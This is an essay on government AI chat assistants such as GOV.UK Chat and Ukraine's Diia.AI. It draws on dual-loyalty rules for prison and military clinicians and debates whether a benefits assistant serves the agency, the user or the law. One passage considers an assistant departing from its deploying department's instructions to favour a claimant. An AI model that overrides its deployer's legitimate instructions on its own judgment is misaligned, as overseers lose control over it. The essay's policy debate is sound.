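# AI assistants that governments deploy to people subject to state power

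## What government AI assistants are and what agencies can do to their users

Governments now offer the public AI assistants, which are chat programs that answer questions about benefits, tax, visas and fines and, in a few places, handle some of the paperwork. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. Many of the people who use them depend on the state for their income or for permission to stay in the country, or owe it money. The *deploying agency* is the public body that commissions an assistant, writes its instructions and is responsible for it. The *user* is the person who talks to the assistant and is subject to the power of that agency or another part of the state.

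An *information assistant* only answers questions and does not decide cases or take steps in them. One example is GOV.UK Chat, which the British government officially launched in May 2026 in the app for its central website, GOV.UK. An *agent* carries out steps for the user, such as ordering a certificate. The best-known government example is Ukraine's Diia.AI. A *back-office tool* helps officials process cases, and the people whose cases they process never see it.

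Japan's Gennai platform comes close to that last description. Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, wrote in RBC-Ukraine's *Епоха AI-агентів* in August 2026 that Japan was extending Gennai to some 180,000 staff in 39 agencies, where it helps draft documents, sort public comments and prepare replies. Gennai is therefore a general office tool, and is a back-office tool in the strict sense only when an official uses it on a particular person's case. Britain's Home Office has tested a clearer example, a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims.

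The distinction between information assistants and agents may soon disappear. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that builds GOV.UK Chat, has been exploring how the chatbot could handle simple transactions, and credits Diia.AI as the inspiration. It is also working on ways to pass users from GOV.UK Chat to a department's own AI agent. In July 2026, GDS's products director still described agentic features as something the team was exploring (Cummings 2026, *GOV.UK app*).

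### Why agencies deploy them

The most obvious reason agencies deploy these assistants is the volume of contact they handle. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, handles about 100,000 calls a day and the driver licensing agency about 45,000 letters, according to a government review reported in Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. In the early 2010s, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for residence and citizenship, was taking over a million calls a month, most of them about things already on its website, according to an undated University of Notre Dame case study. USCIS responded by launching a chatbot named Emma in December 2015.

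The agencies also argue that users gain. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, DSIT's launch announcement for GOV.UK Chat, cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, which would free staff for complex cases. GDS gives the example of a new parent who asks what help is available. The answer has to combine what the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department each offer, and a parent who misses one may lose money. An assistant that can give all this information in one reply, at any hour, is useful to that parent.

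The war has left Ukraine short of people to run public services, and the Atlantic Council's *The West can learn from Ukraine's AI future vision beyond the battlefield* attributes the state's interest in AI agents to this shortage. In *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, Koval, a deputy digital minister, presents voice access as a matter of inclusion.

These are mostly good reasons, though the savings are harder to establish than the need. People sometimes still call with questions that a chatbot could answer, and the Notre Dame study points to the many online guides that teach people how to get past Emma to a human being.

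### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

The fullest public description of the system is a transparency record that DSIT published in October 2025. It covers a test version that was open to at most 2,000 people for four weeks. According to Cummings, users have since asked GOV.UK Chat, "is there financial help for someone who is unable to work?" The test version would have processed that question as follows.

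The system first scans the question for personal data. It uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a certain shape: sixteen digits in a row look like a bank card number, and characters on either side of an @ sign look like an email address. If a pattern matches, the system rejects the question and informs the user. Our question contains nothing of the kind and goes through. (So would a sentence about the user's illness, since illness has no fixed shape for a pattern to catch.)

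A language model then classifies the question. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls this step question routing, in which the model picks a response strategy from a predefined set depending on whether the user has sent a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer. Our example question is about what help is available, so it should count as a question for the guidance. "Should I give up work and claim?" would more likely count as a request for advice, and the system would direct the user elsewhere. A separate guardrail blocks harmful or inappropriate questions before the system writes an answer.

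The system then searches for relevant passages from GOV.UK, which holds over 700,000 pages. The team filters out documents that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuited to a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages. Software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, or chunks. An embedding model, Amazon's Titan, turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The same model turns the question into a vector, and the system looks for the chunks whose vectors are nearest to it. A common measure of nearness between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Searching by meaning lets a question about being "unable to work" find a page on Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for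 people whose health limits their work, even if the page uses different words. A second ranking then favours more current and relevant types of document.

The system sends the best chunks to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from the chunks and cite them. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. Without retrieval, a language model answers from its training data, which may be out of date or may describe another country's rules. Retrieval gives the model relevant text with each question, and GDS can change the answers by changing the pages, without training a model. If the search returns the wrong chunks, however, the model writes a fluent answer from the wrong material. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, GDS has the system give a partial answer and direct the user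 to the closest pages.

Another language model checks the draft's tone and quality, and whether it gives advice, before the user sees it. The model should pass a list of the benefits available to people who cannot work, but reject a recommendation to claim one of them over another. The user then sees the answer with links to its source pages and a reminder to check them.

The tool does not use the user's own records, and DSIT states that it neither makes decisions nor assists in making them. Everything in its index comes from a single publisher and is the government's own account of its rules, so the index does not include a welfare charity's handbook on how to challenge a refusal.

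### The version that the public uses

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government*, 2026). It opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and announced it on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. It now puts the guidance at 80,000 pages and reports the same level of performance as in the recent pilot.

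It is less clear how much the system has changed since the test. The technical account that GDS published the day after the launch covers it only up to the 2025 version. The official user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), updated in March 2026, confirms that the chatbot answers only from GOV.UK guidance, links to its sources and uses earlier messages as context. It says the answers come from the same language model as Anthropic's Claude chatbot but gives no version number. The routing, retrieval and double guardrail are probably still in place, but neither document shows whether the model is still Sonnet 4.

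The consumer organisation Which? tried the launched version on readers' tax questions. According to its article *Government launches AI chatbot*, the chatbot gives no professional advice on tax, money or law, and it offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. It blocks phone numbers and bank details but lets users enter a salary. It is still an information assistant, available only in the app and labelled "experimental".

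### Diia.AI, an assistant that acts

Diia is Ukraine's official app and web portal for public services, and the app has over 24 million users, according to Koval. Its assistant, Diia.AI, appeared on the portal in autumn 2025 with one service it could complete by itself, issuing income certificates. The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) explains that a user asks for the certificate in writing, then receives it in their portal account along with an email notification. According to the same entry, the assistant uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, further tuned on Ukrainian government material, and a split infrastructure keeps state registry data out of the cloud.

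Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation brought the agent to the mobile app on 14 May 2026, the day of the British launch. The ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists three services: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and payment of traffic fines. The agent can start a conversation about a new fine by sending a notice to the chat with a payment link.

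Users can also ask about their fines in the Diia app's chat. According to a Ukrainian news report, *У застосунку Дія зʼявилася нова функція* ("A new function has appeared in the Diia app"), the chat lists each fine with its date, amount and details. The user picks one, confirms the payment and receives a receipt, and can then check in the chat whether the payment has gone through. The chat also explains how to contest a fine, or how to shift liability when someone else was responsible for the car.

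Currently, the agent finds the debt and the user pays it. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ в "Дії" зможе сам платити штрафи* reported in August 2026 that Kyslyi had described plans for the agent to make payments itself. A user could give it a standing instruction to pay small fines, such as those up to 200 hryvnias, as soon as they appear. Kyslyi said fines were the agent's most popular function. Automatic payment would spare people a chore, but some would pay fines they could have contested.

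The ministry's usage figures have climbed quickly. Interfax-Ukraine's *Понад 1 млн українців вже скористалися ШІ-агентом у застосунку "Дія"* (2026) reported the first million app users about a week after the May launch, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reported three million after a month. In the latest count, published in his November 2026 column *Создаем технологическое будущее во время войны*, digital minister Ferchuk wrote that the agent had helped 3.7 million people in the previous three months and had more than 10 million users in all. These are the government's own figures, and they may count people who opened the chat only once. Even if the real number is much lower, the agent reaches far more people than GOV.UK Chat did at its launch.

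### What the state can do to the user

The powers behind these chat windows vary by country, but British law gives a fair idea of their reach.

**Benefits.** The Department for Work and Pensions can suspend, reduce or end a payment. Under the Social Security Administration Act 1992, as amended in 2012, it can also recover overpaid Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, even when the overpayment was the department's own mistake. It can take the money out of later benefit payments, or order an employer to deduct it from wages, without going to court first.

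**Tax.** HMRC adds interest and penalties to a late payment and can seize and sell a debtor's goods. For debts of £1,000 or more, the Finance (No. 2) Act 2015 lets HMRC take money from a bank account without a court order if it leaves the person at least £5,000. It can also ask a court to make the debtor bankrupt.

The Home Office decides whether a person who seeks asylum in Britain may stay. If it refuses and any appeal fails, it can remove them from the country, and it can detain them beforehand. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states from returning refugees to places where their life or freedom is threatened, but a wrong refusal can lead the Home Office to do this.

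**Policing.** In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows an officer to arrest a suspect without a warrant on reasonable grounds. The police can ordinarily hold the suspect for 24 hours before charge, or up to 96 hours in more serious cases if a court agrees. The suspect may then be prosecuted and, if convicted, sent to prison.

An information assistant exercises none of these powers, but it can still expose a user to them. For example, a claimant might ask whether a few hours of paid work matter and come away wrongly believing that there is no need to report them. The benefit continues at the old rate, and when the department later finds the earnings, the claimant owes the difference and may be suspected of fraud.

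### Why a shop's chatbot is a poor comparison

A customer who gets a bad answer from a shop's chatbot can buy elsewhere, but a taxpayer cannot choose another tax authority, and an asylum seeker cannot take the claim to another Home Office. Users can often avoid the assistant, but not the agency. GOV.UK's pages remain open to anyone with a browser, and Ferchuk insists that Ukraine is keeping its paper route.

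The agency also holds more kinds of information about a user than a shop, which has a record of purchases. Its records may cover income, address, family and immigration history, much of which people are required to supply. Ukraine plans to use such data to help people find services. InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) describes a scheme in which Diia would use the registries to identify students, for example, and suggest programmes and payments open to them. An agency can also use the same registries to find people receiving things they are not entitled to.

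Mistakes by a government assistant can also do more harm than a wrong answer about a refund policy, which loses a customer the price of a small purchase. Someone misinformed about a benefit or an asylum deadline can lose a month's rent or the right to remain. Some private firms, such as banks and landlords, can do nearly as much damage, but a private creditor generally has to persuade a court before it can take money for a disputed debt, whereas HMRC in many cases does not.

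The imbalance affects how people behave in the chat. The Notre Dame study argues that it sets Emma apart from ordinary customer-service chatbots, because Emma speaks from a position of authority and some users volunteered personal details they thought they had to give to get an answer. How much this matters depends partly on who runs the assistant. GDS, which runs GOV.UK Chat, does not decide benefit claims or tax bills, and DSIT's record for the test version lists no data-sharing agreements. USCIS runs Emma and also decides the applications of the people who ask Emma for help.

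## Dual loyalty in prison and military medicine

Prison doctors have long worked under an arrangement like the one between USCIS and Emma. A prison employs the doctor who treats a prisoner's back pain, and it may also want that doctor to say whether the prisoner is fit to work or to spend a week in a punishment cell. Army doctors treat soldiers whose commanders want them back with their units. Over decades, often after terrible failures, the medical profession has written rules for clinicians in this position. Those rules are a good guide to what other helpers employed by the state owe the people they help.

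### What counts as dual loyalty

The usual definition of dual loyalty comes from *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (2002), a report by the American campaign group Physicians for Human Rights and the University of Cape Town. They produced it through a panel of clinicians, lawyers and ethicists called the International Dual Loyalty Working Group. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had recently shown how health professionals went along with torture and racist health services under apartheid.

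The report defines dual loyalty as a "clinical role conflict between professional duties to a patient and obligations" to a third party, such as an employer, an insurance company or the state. The obligations can be "express or implied, real or perceived". A doctor can therefore face this conflict without receiving an order, for instance if she assumes that the prison governor wants her to leave an injury out of the notes.

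Physicians for Human Rights does not count ordinary conflicts of interest as dual loyalty. A doctor who owns part of a clinic and sends her patients there may gain at their expense, but no outside authority is asking for her allegiance. It also excludes ordinary triage, in which a doctor chooses between patients on medical grounds. A doctor does face dual loyalty if she chooses by race or sex to serve some social aim, or if an insurer's payment rules push her towards worse treatment.

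Forensic examiners openly collect evidence for a court or an agency. A doctor who assesses a disability claim may write a report that causes the claimant to lose the benefit. Physicians for Human Rights accepts this because nobody could settle such claims fairly without objective medical evidence. The examiner has to tell the claimant what the examination is for and that the agency will see the results. A problem arises when the claimant mistakes the examiner for his own doctor and talks to her as one. American courts have faced this problem in psychiatric examinations of defendants.

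An examiner who is open about her role still has duties to the claimant. She may not shape her findings to suit the agency, and she should leave out medical details irrelevant to the claim. If the claimant is in distress, the examiner has to offer treatment or find someone who can.

### The rules for clinicians

The 2002 guidelines require clinicians to side with the patient when the state's interests conflict with the patient's human rights. A clinician may depart from that loyalty only under an exception that a competent professional body has set in advance, and she has to tell the patient. The body must know medical ethics and be free of undue state influence. A statute alone is not enough, since it may itself violate human rights.

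Physicians for Human Rights does not want clinicians to weigh society's interests against a patient's rights on their own. That makes sense when an employer is pressing them for an answer, but it gives them little guidance where no professional body has written an exception. The guidelines are only proposals, and some members of the working group disagreed with parts of them.

In prisons, the guidelines call for consultations with no guards within earshot. The doctor may share information to protect other people's health, as with a contagious disease or abuse between prisoners, but only as much as that purpose requires. She should discuss such cases with colleagues outside the prison. She may not perform medical procedures for security purposes, and she may take part in a body search only if there is a medical reason or the prisoner asks for her. If he asks for her, she must make sure he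 understands that she is acting as an examiner and no longer as his doctor.

Medical bodies have disagreed about those searches. The World Medical Association (WMA), the international federation of national medical associations, held that doctors should take part in searches of body cavities because they know how to avoid injury. The British Medical Association replied that a doctor who does so without the prisoner's genuine consent becomes a wielder of force. I find no clean way to have both. -- 

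A doctor who stays away cannot prevent an injury, and a doctor who attends lends her skill to the search.

Physicians for Human Rights wants one clinician to treat an asylum seeker and another to evaluate the person's claim, but it admits that this is rare, partly because few clinicians have the specialist knowledge. Some jobs combine the roles by design. *Forensic mental health professionals' perceptions of their dual loyalty conflict* (Merkt, Haesen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with clinicians who provide court-ordered treatment and have to look after both the patient's well-being and the public's security. It notes that these clinicians lack clear practical guidelines.

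The report does not expect individual clinicians to hold out alone. It asks governments to change the terms of employment:

- Prison doctors should not report to prison administrators, and their pay should come from another body, such as a health department.
- Contracts should put the duty to report abuses above any secrecy clause.
- Staff should rotate out of closed institutions before they come to identify with them.
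- An independent ombudsman should take reports of violations, and the law should protect whistleblowers from reprisals.

Full independence may be impossible in an army. There, the report asks that clinicians answer to other clinicians rather than to operational commanders.

Some of these ideas have since entered international standards. The Nelson Mandela Rules, the United Nations' minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners (United Nations, 2015), hold prison clinicians to the same ethical and professional standards as clinicians in the community. They require member states to keep medical examinations fully confidential. Under the rules, a prison director who disagrees with a doctor's advice on conditions such as food or hygiene must send that advice to a higher authority, along with the director's own report. The rules are not a treaty, however, and prisoners usually cannot sue on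 them directly.

### Certifying a prisoner fit for solitary confinement

The UN's original 1955 prison rules allowed close confinement as a punishment only if a medical officer had examined the prisoner and certified in writing that he could stand it. The drafters meant this as a safeguard, but it also made the doctor's signature a step in the punishment. A prisoner who knows his doctor can clear him for close confinement has a reason to lie to her.

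Physicians for Human Rights rejects such certificates, including those that declare a prisoner fit to stay in solitary confinement. The Mandela Rules similarly give health staff no role in imposing disciplinary sanctions, but require them to visit isolated prisoners every day, report any harm to the prison director and recommend changes when a prisoner's health requires them. The World Medical Association's statement on solitary confinement also tells doctors not to declare anyone fit for it.

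A sick prisoner could go into isolation without anyone noticing. Daily visits reduce this risk, since the doctor can still treat the prisoner and press for his release from isolation. I don't think they fully solve the problem, because officers may take her silence after a visit as certifying that he is fit for isolation.

Even so, a doctor who can only object to isolation is in a better position than one whose approval it requires.

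According to *Penitentiary Medicine Education in Italy* (2026), Italian prison doctors still certify whether prisoners are fit for solitary confinement, although their service is formally separate from the prison administration. The article treats this as a public function that requires legal training, not as a conflict of interest, which is hard to reconcile with the Mandela Rules.

### Force-feeding at Guantánamo

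At the height of the 2013 hunger strike at Guantánamo Bay, the US military counted 106 of the 166 detainees as participants and was feeding about 45 of them by tube. Guards strapped each man into a restraint chair, and medical staff passed a tube through his nose into his stomach. A 2006 Defense Department instruction allowed treatment without consent to prevent death or serious harm.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Tokyo (1975) forbids doctors to artificially feed a prisoner who refuses food and can understand the consequences. Its Declaration of Malta, on hunger strikes, has called force-feeding competent strikers unacceptable since 2006, and states that a doctor with dual loyalties owes her first duty to the patient. Physicians for Human Rights also tells clinicians not to give in to a third party whose main concern may not be the patient's welfare.

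Defenders of force-feeding point out that a state is responsible for the lives of people it locks up, and that a detainee may be starving himself because other detainees are pressing him to. The Malta declaration addresses the second point by asking the doctor to speak with the hunger striker in private to find out what he really wants. This only works if he trusts the doctor, and he has little reason to do so if his doctors also feed him by force.

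In July 2014, a Guantánamo detainee told his lawyer that a Navy nurse had refused to continue force-feeding hunger strikers. The Navy sent the nurse home and considered a court-martial. It then tried to discharge him after about 18 years of service, which could have cost him his pension, but dropped the attempt in 2015. The American Nurses Association had supported him. Also in 2015, the Defense Health Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended excusing clinicians from procedures that violate their professional ethics.

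Other staff continued the feeding after the nurse refused, but his refusal made the dispute public. His profession's code gave him grounds for refusing that did not depend on his own opinion. He was nearly punished for it, which shows why the 2002 report puts so much weight on protection from reprisals.

Secrecy laws can make it riskier for clinicians to report bad conditions. *The Health Care Consequences Of Australian Immigration Policies* (Sanggaran, Haire and Zion, 2016) describes clinicians working in Australian immigration detention who could not serve both their patients and their employer. A 2015 law had threatened detention staff with up to two years in prison for disclosing what they learned at work, and the government did not exempt health professionals until late 2016. The paper also calls for outside monitoring of detention, so that exposing bad conditions would not depend on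 staff alone.

### Clinicians who advised interrogators

From 2002, psychiatrists and psychologists at Guantánamo worked in behavioral science consultation teams, which advised interrogators on how to question detainees. Bloche and Marks, in *Doctors and Interrogators at Guantanamo Bay* (2005), reported that these advisers had routine access to detainees' health information. If a detainee told a doctor about a phobia, interrogators could therefore learn of it and use it against him.

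Pentagon officials argued that the advisers did not owe detainees a doctor's duties because they weren't treating anyone. On this view, the arrangement respected role separation because some clinicians treated detainees and others advised. That argument conflicts with the 2002 guidelines, under which clinicians keep their ethical duties even in non-treating roles. The guidelines also bar military clinicians from cooperating in torture or in cruel or degrading treatment, whether directly, indirectly or through paperwork. The American Medical Association went further in 2006 and barred doctors from participating directly in any interrogation.

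In 2005, a task force of the American Psychological Association allowed the association's members to advise interrogators. Ten years later, an independent review led by the lawyer David Hoffman found that association officials had coordinated with the Defense Department to keep the ethics guidance loose, and the association then banned the practice. The 2002 report relies on professional bodies to define the exceptions to loyalty, but the Hoffman review shows that this can fail badly when the body is too close to the state.

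Physicians for Human Rights describes a case from 1997, when the provincial health department asked a teaching hospital in Cape Town to refuse treatment to illegal immigrants and report them to the Department of Home Affairs. The hospital's ethics committee decided that clinicians should not act as gatekeepers, so the hospital gave the job to its clerks. This spared the doctors a conflict of loyalty but did nothing for the patients. Separating the roles protects people only if those helping them don't pass on their information, and if whoever does the other job must also respect their rights.

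### Fitness for duty

The institution has a much better claim in some military cases. Suppose a helicopter pilot tells an army psychiatrist that he has panic attacks. His crew and passengers depend on him and cannot judge the risk themselves. The commander legitimately needs to know that the pilot should not fly.

A military psychiatrist can report that a pilot should not fly for three months and leave out the diagnosis and what the pilot said, because the commander does not need to know the reason. Physicians for Human Rights compares this decision to a civilian employer's check on fitness for work, except that a soldier cannot withhold consent and leave. Only the people who decide on the pilot's assignment should receive the report, and the pilot should know what it contains. Since 2011, the Defense Department's rules on mental health care have included a presumption against telling commanders,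 with listed exceptions such as a risk of harm to others or to the mission.

Even this narrow disclosure has drawbacks. In a small unit, people may guess the reason from the conclusion, and a pilot who expects to lose his flying duties may hide his symptoms and keep flying. Confidentiality therefore benefits the army as well as the pilot, but no rule fully removes the trade-off between confidentiality and disclosure.

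Armies often argue that volunteers gave up some of their privacy when they joined. The 2002 report accepts that this may justify necessary disclosures, but doubts that it applies to conscripts. People who need a benefit or asylum are more like conscripts than volunteers, since they can hardly choose to go without.

The report allows the institution less influence over how doctors treat the wounded. A commander may want doctors to treat lightly injured soldiers first because they can soon fight again. This could conceivably save more lives overall in some battles, but the report calls it unacceptable because it raises the risk that the badly wounded will die.

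### What the 2025 review found

*A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings* (Suh, Robinson and Kaplan, 2025) is the most recent survey of such cases. It covers 63 papers that discuss dual loyalty among clinicians working directly in custodial settings, which ranged from prisons and immigration detention to psychiatric wards and combat zones. The papers were selected from 639 results of a search of PubMed, Web of Science and Embase for English-language papers published up to February 2024. Two reviewers coded each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements.

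They sorted the competing loyalties into five categories:

- institutions and organisations, such as hospitals, armies and immigration agencies
- laws and regulations, such as mandatory reporting rules
- ethical and moral responsibilities, including the clinician's personal morals
- social and public responsibilities, such as public safety and the allocation of resources
- other individuals

This is broader than the 2002 definition, which requires an obligation to a third party. A clinician's personal morals are not a third party, and they may lead her to side with the patient.

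Suh and colleagues also found five kinds of harm. Clinicians withheld or delayed care, treated people against their will, broke confidentiality, took part in cruel or unnecessary procedures, and falsified or omitted medical records. The review cannot show how common these harms are. It mixes interviews and case reports with ethical arguments, and the reviewers sometimes inferred the conflict when a paper did not use the term "dual loyalty".

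Some of the review's most useful evidence comes from outside the 63 papers, in a discussion of ordinary American hospitals that receive patients from jails. In one survey it cites, nearly half of clinicians did not ask correctional staff to leave the room when taking a history or examining the patient, and 42% shared care plans with those staff without a clear justification. These clinicians did not work for the prison, but they may have deferred to a uniformed officer or not known the rules. In another study, fewer than half of clinicians knew how to find their hospital's policy on patients in custody.

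### Does moving prison health care to health ministries help?

Reformers have long hoped that a change of employer would reduce these pressures. *From Defensive Paranoia to …Openness to Outside Scrutiny* (Duvall, 2018) describes how prison doctors in England and Wales around 1980 worked for the Prison Service and were subject to the Official Secrets Act. Their careers depended on an employer whose main concern was order and security. Prisoners' groups and some doctors argued that only a transfer to the National Health Service (NHS) would solve the problem.

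The World Health Organization's 2003 Moscow Declaration recommended a closer role for health ministries in prison care (*Health and risk behaviors and risky conditions*, 2025). The reasons are partly financial. In *Hepatitis C in Israeli prisons*, Michaeli, Litvin and Davidovitch (2020) found that doctors employed by Israel's prison service made decisions that departed from professional standards and matched their employer's financial interests. National funding for new drugs did not cover the prison service, and the health ministry had no clear authority to set the prison service's policy.

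The best evidence on outcomes comes from Canada, where six provinces have moved or are moving prison health care to their health ministries. *Integration across sectors* (2026) reports that in British Columbia the transfer improved clinicians' job satisfaction, led more people to use health services after release, and was associated with fewer deaths from overdose and from all causes. The mortality finding is encouraging but hard to interpret, because overdose deaths also depend on the street drug supply and on treatment outside prison, and both changed greatly in those years.

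*Healthcare in prison* (Bowstead, 2023) combines prison inspectors' surveys in England from 2000 to 2021, with up to 95,000 respondents, to compare prisoners' experience before and after NHS England took over commissioning their healthcare in April 2013. The comparison does not cleanly separate NHS from pre-NHS commissioning, because local NHS bodies had been commissioning prison care since the mid-2000s. The surveys cover access to clinicians and the quality of care, but a prisoner could rate both highly without knowing that his doctor passes information to the wing officers.

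Patients may also remain suspicious after a transfer. According to the Italian article, prisoners may see the doctor as part of the prison authority and fear that what they say will affect their legal position. *Equivalence of care, confidentiality, and professional independence must underpin the hospital care* (Eichelberger, Wertli and Tran, 2023) reports similar distrust among patients in custody and argues for cutting every hierarchical tie between health staff and the prison.

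On this evidence, a transfer probably improves care, and it removes one source of pressure on clinicians. It is much less certain that a transfer makes clinicians more loyal to their patients, because the studies mostly measure other things.

### Four requirements for anyone who helps on the state's behalf

These rules come from medicine, but four of them make sense for other helpers too:

1. Whoever helps a person should have a separate role from whoever assesses, investigates or punishes that person, and should not approve the punishment either.
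2. The helper should give a warning before the person discloses anything. It should cover whom the helper works for, who will see the answers and what they may do with them.
3. The helper should control the records and share only what an exception set in advance allows. Where a conclusion is enough, the agency should not get the conversation behind it. The use of therapy notes in American immigration cases shows what can happen otherwise.
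4. The helper's reporting line should run outside the agency, and so should its pay and any complaints about it.

Software can display the warning, although a clinician can also check that the patient has understood it. Separating roles and controlling records are largely matters of organisation, and an agency could build an assistant with no connection to its fraud investigators. In medicine, though, both safeguards also rely on someone who will refuse when a superior asks for an exception.

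The outside reporting line is the safeguard that most needs a human in the role, because it protects people who object and disciplines those who do not. An AI assistant has no licence to lose, and the agency can rewrite its instructions if it refuses a request. The professional duties would have to fall on the people who build and run the assistant, most of whom do not belong to a profession that could bar them from practising.

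## Whose interests a government assistant should serve

Under the clinicians' guidelines, a doctor sides with the patient in extreme cases, when the state threatens the patient's human rights. Most questions that people ask a benefits or tax assistant involve no such threat. The agency isn't trying to hurt anyone, and the claimant wants money that she may or may not be due. Someone has to decide whose side the assistant takes, if any.

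A government assistant could serve the agency that deploys it, the user or the law. Which of these it serves could also depend on its task.

### The claimant's partner

A 30-year-old woman rents a flat in Leeds and claims Universal Credit as a single person. Her boyfriend rents a room across town but sleeps at her flat four nights a week. She opens the benefits department's assistant and asks whether she has to declare him.

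Under the Welfare Reform Act 2012, unmarried partners count as a couple if they live in the same household as though they were married, and a couple normally has to claim jointly. To decide whether two people are a couple, officials and tribunals consider the questions that the High Court approved in *Crake v Supplementary Benefits Commission* (1982): whether they share a household and money, how stable the relationship is, whether it is sexual, whether they have children, and whether other people know them as a couple. No single answer decides the matter. Many claimants believe that spending a certain number of nights together makes two people a couple, but British law has no such rule. Two people who spend four nights a week together may count as a couple if they share bills, but may not if they keep separate homes and separate money.

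Whether the department treats them as a couple greatly affects how much money they receive. Since April 2026, the standard allowance has been about £425 a month for a single person aged 25 or over and about £667 for a couple. If the boyfriend takes home £1,500 a month, the department deducts 55% of that, or £825, which reduces the couple's allowance to nothing (leaving aside any help with rent). If he has no income and claims nothing himself, a joint claim would bring in £242 a month more than her current claim.

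If they are a couple and she dishonestly fails to declare him, she commits an offence. If they are not a couple and she declares him anyway, the department can suspend her payments while it investigates. Advising her to declare him just in case is therefore safe for the department but not necessarily for her.

### Loyalty to the agency

The case for serving the agency has three premises:

1. Voters elect a government, and its ministers answer to Parliament for how a department treats claimants.
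2. Nobody elected the assistant. If it departs from the department's instructions to favour a claimant, it puts the judgment of whoever trained it above that of elected people.
3. Other citizens pay for mistakes and fraud, and they aren't in the chat to object.

It follows that the assistant should do what the department wants, within the law. Robert Armstrong, then head of the British civil service, stated the second premise in a 1985 memorandum on officials' duties, which said that civil servants have no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from the government of the day. The third premise also matters. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in the year to March 2025 through fraud and error.

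An assistant built on this view would ask for the boyfriend's name and which nights he usually stays, tell the claimant to report him and let the department decide, and save the conversation to her file. It would not bring up facts that might show she is single, since nobody instructed it to.

The argument conflates the elected government with the agency. Parliament passed a law that entitles her to the single rate if she is single. A department that saves money because claimants don't know about this entitlement is working against Parliament. Agencies also break the law outright, as Australia's did in the Robodebt scheme when it demanded repayment of debts that people did not owe.

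Defenders of this view can reply that courts, auditors and ministers exist to correct a department and do so openly, whereas a chatbot that departs from its instructions does so in millions of private conversations. This is a good reason not to want an assistant that improvises, but it doesn't justify the department writing instructions that favour itself. If "within the law" is treated as a real limit, the view comes much closer to requiring impartiality.

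### Loyalty to the user

The best-known argument for siding with the user comes from Jack Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is someone whom the law obliges to act for another person's benefit. In Balkin's account, people depend on a lawyer's skill, cannot easily check her work, and give her sensitive information because she invites their trust, so the law forbids her to use that information against them. He argues that online companies are now in a similar position and owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though weaker ones than a lawyer's.

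He had firms like Facebook and Google in mind, but his premises apply at least as well to a benefits assistant. The claimant depends on the department for her income. The department knows how it decides whether two people count as a couple, while she does not, and the chat's friendly tone encourages her to confide in it.

Before asking her anything, a loyal assistant would tell her that there is no rule about nights and explain who could see her answers. It would then ask whether the boyfriend has his own tenancy and who buys the food, and explain how each answer counts. It would suggest that she find his tenancy agreement and talk to an independent adviser before she reports anything, and it would keep no record that the department could search. If her answers suggested that they counted as a couple, it would tell her so plainly, because any overpayment grows every month.

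Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a firm like Facebook earns money by watching its users and selling advertisers access to them. Khan and Pozen doubt that such a firm can be loyal to both its shareholders and its users. They also fear that the flattering word "fiduciary" would distract from structural remedies, such as breaking up dominant firms or restricting their business models.

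Their objection also applies quite well to the state. Officials have legal duties to protect public money, and the department can prosecute the people its assistant talks to. If the department promised these people loyalty, they might confide in the assistant just when they should be careful.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders. Parliament could likewise bar fraud staff from the chat logs, and officials would then have no duty to read them. A prohibition is enough to protect confidentiality, but it works less well for advice, because a department can hardly argue a claimant's case against itself. Khan and Pozen's preference for changing the structure looks right for advice, and the claimant's advocate should sit outside the department.

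### Loyalty to the law

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent also start from trusteeship but reach a different conclusion. Criddle applied the idea to government agencies in *Fiduciary Foundations of Administrative Law* (2006), and Fox-Decent applied it to the state as a whole in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011). Together they extended it to international law in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016).

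In outline, Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that the state holds powers no private person may hold, such as the power to tax or detain, and that the people subject to those powers cannot exercise them and are vulnerable to them. They conclude that, since nobody has a natural right to rule others for his own ends, the state's power is legitimate only if the state holds it on behalf of those people, as a trustee holds property for a beneficiary. But the state has millions of beneficiaries, and their interests conflict. Under ordinary trust law, a trustee with several beneficiaries may not favour one over another and must give each of them proper regard. Criddle and Fox-Decent ask the same of public officials, and they also ask for what they call solicitude, a real concern for the interests of the people a decision affects.

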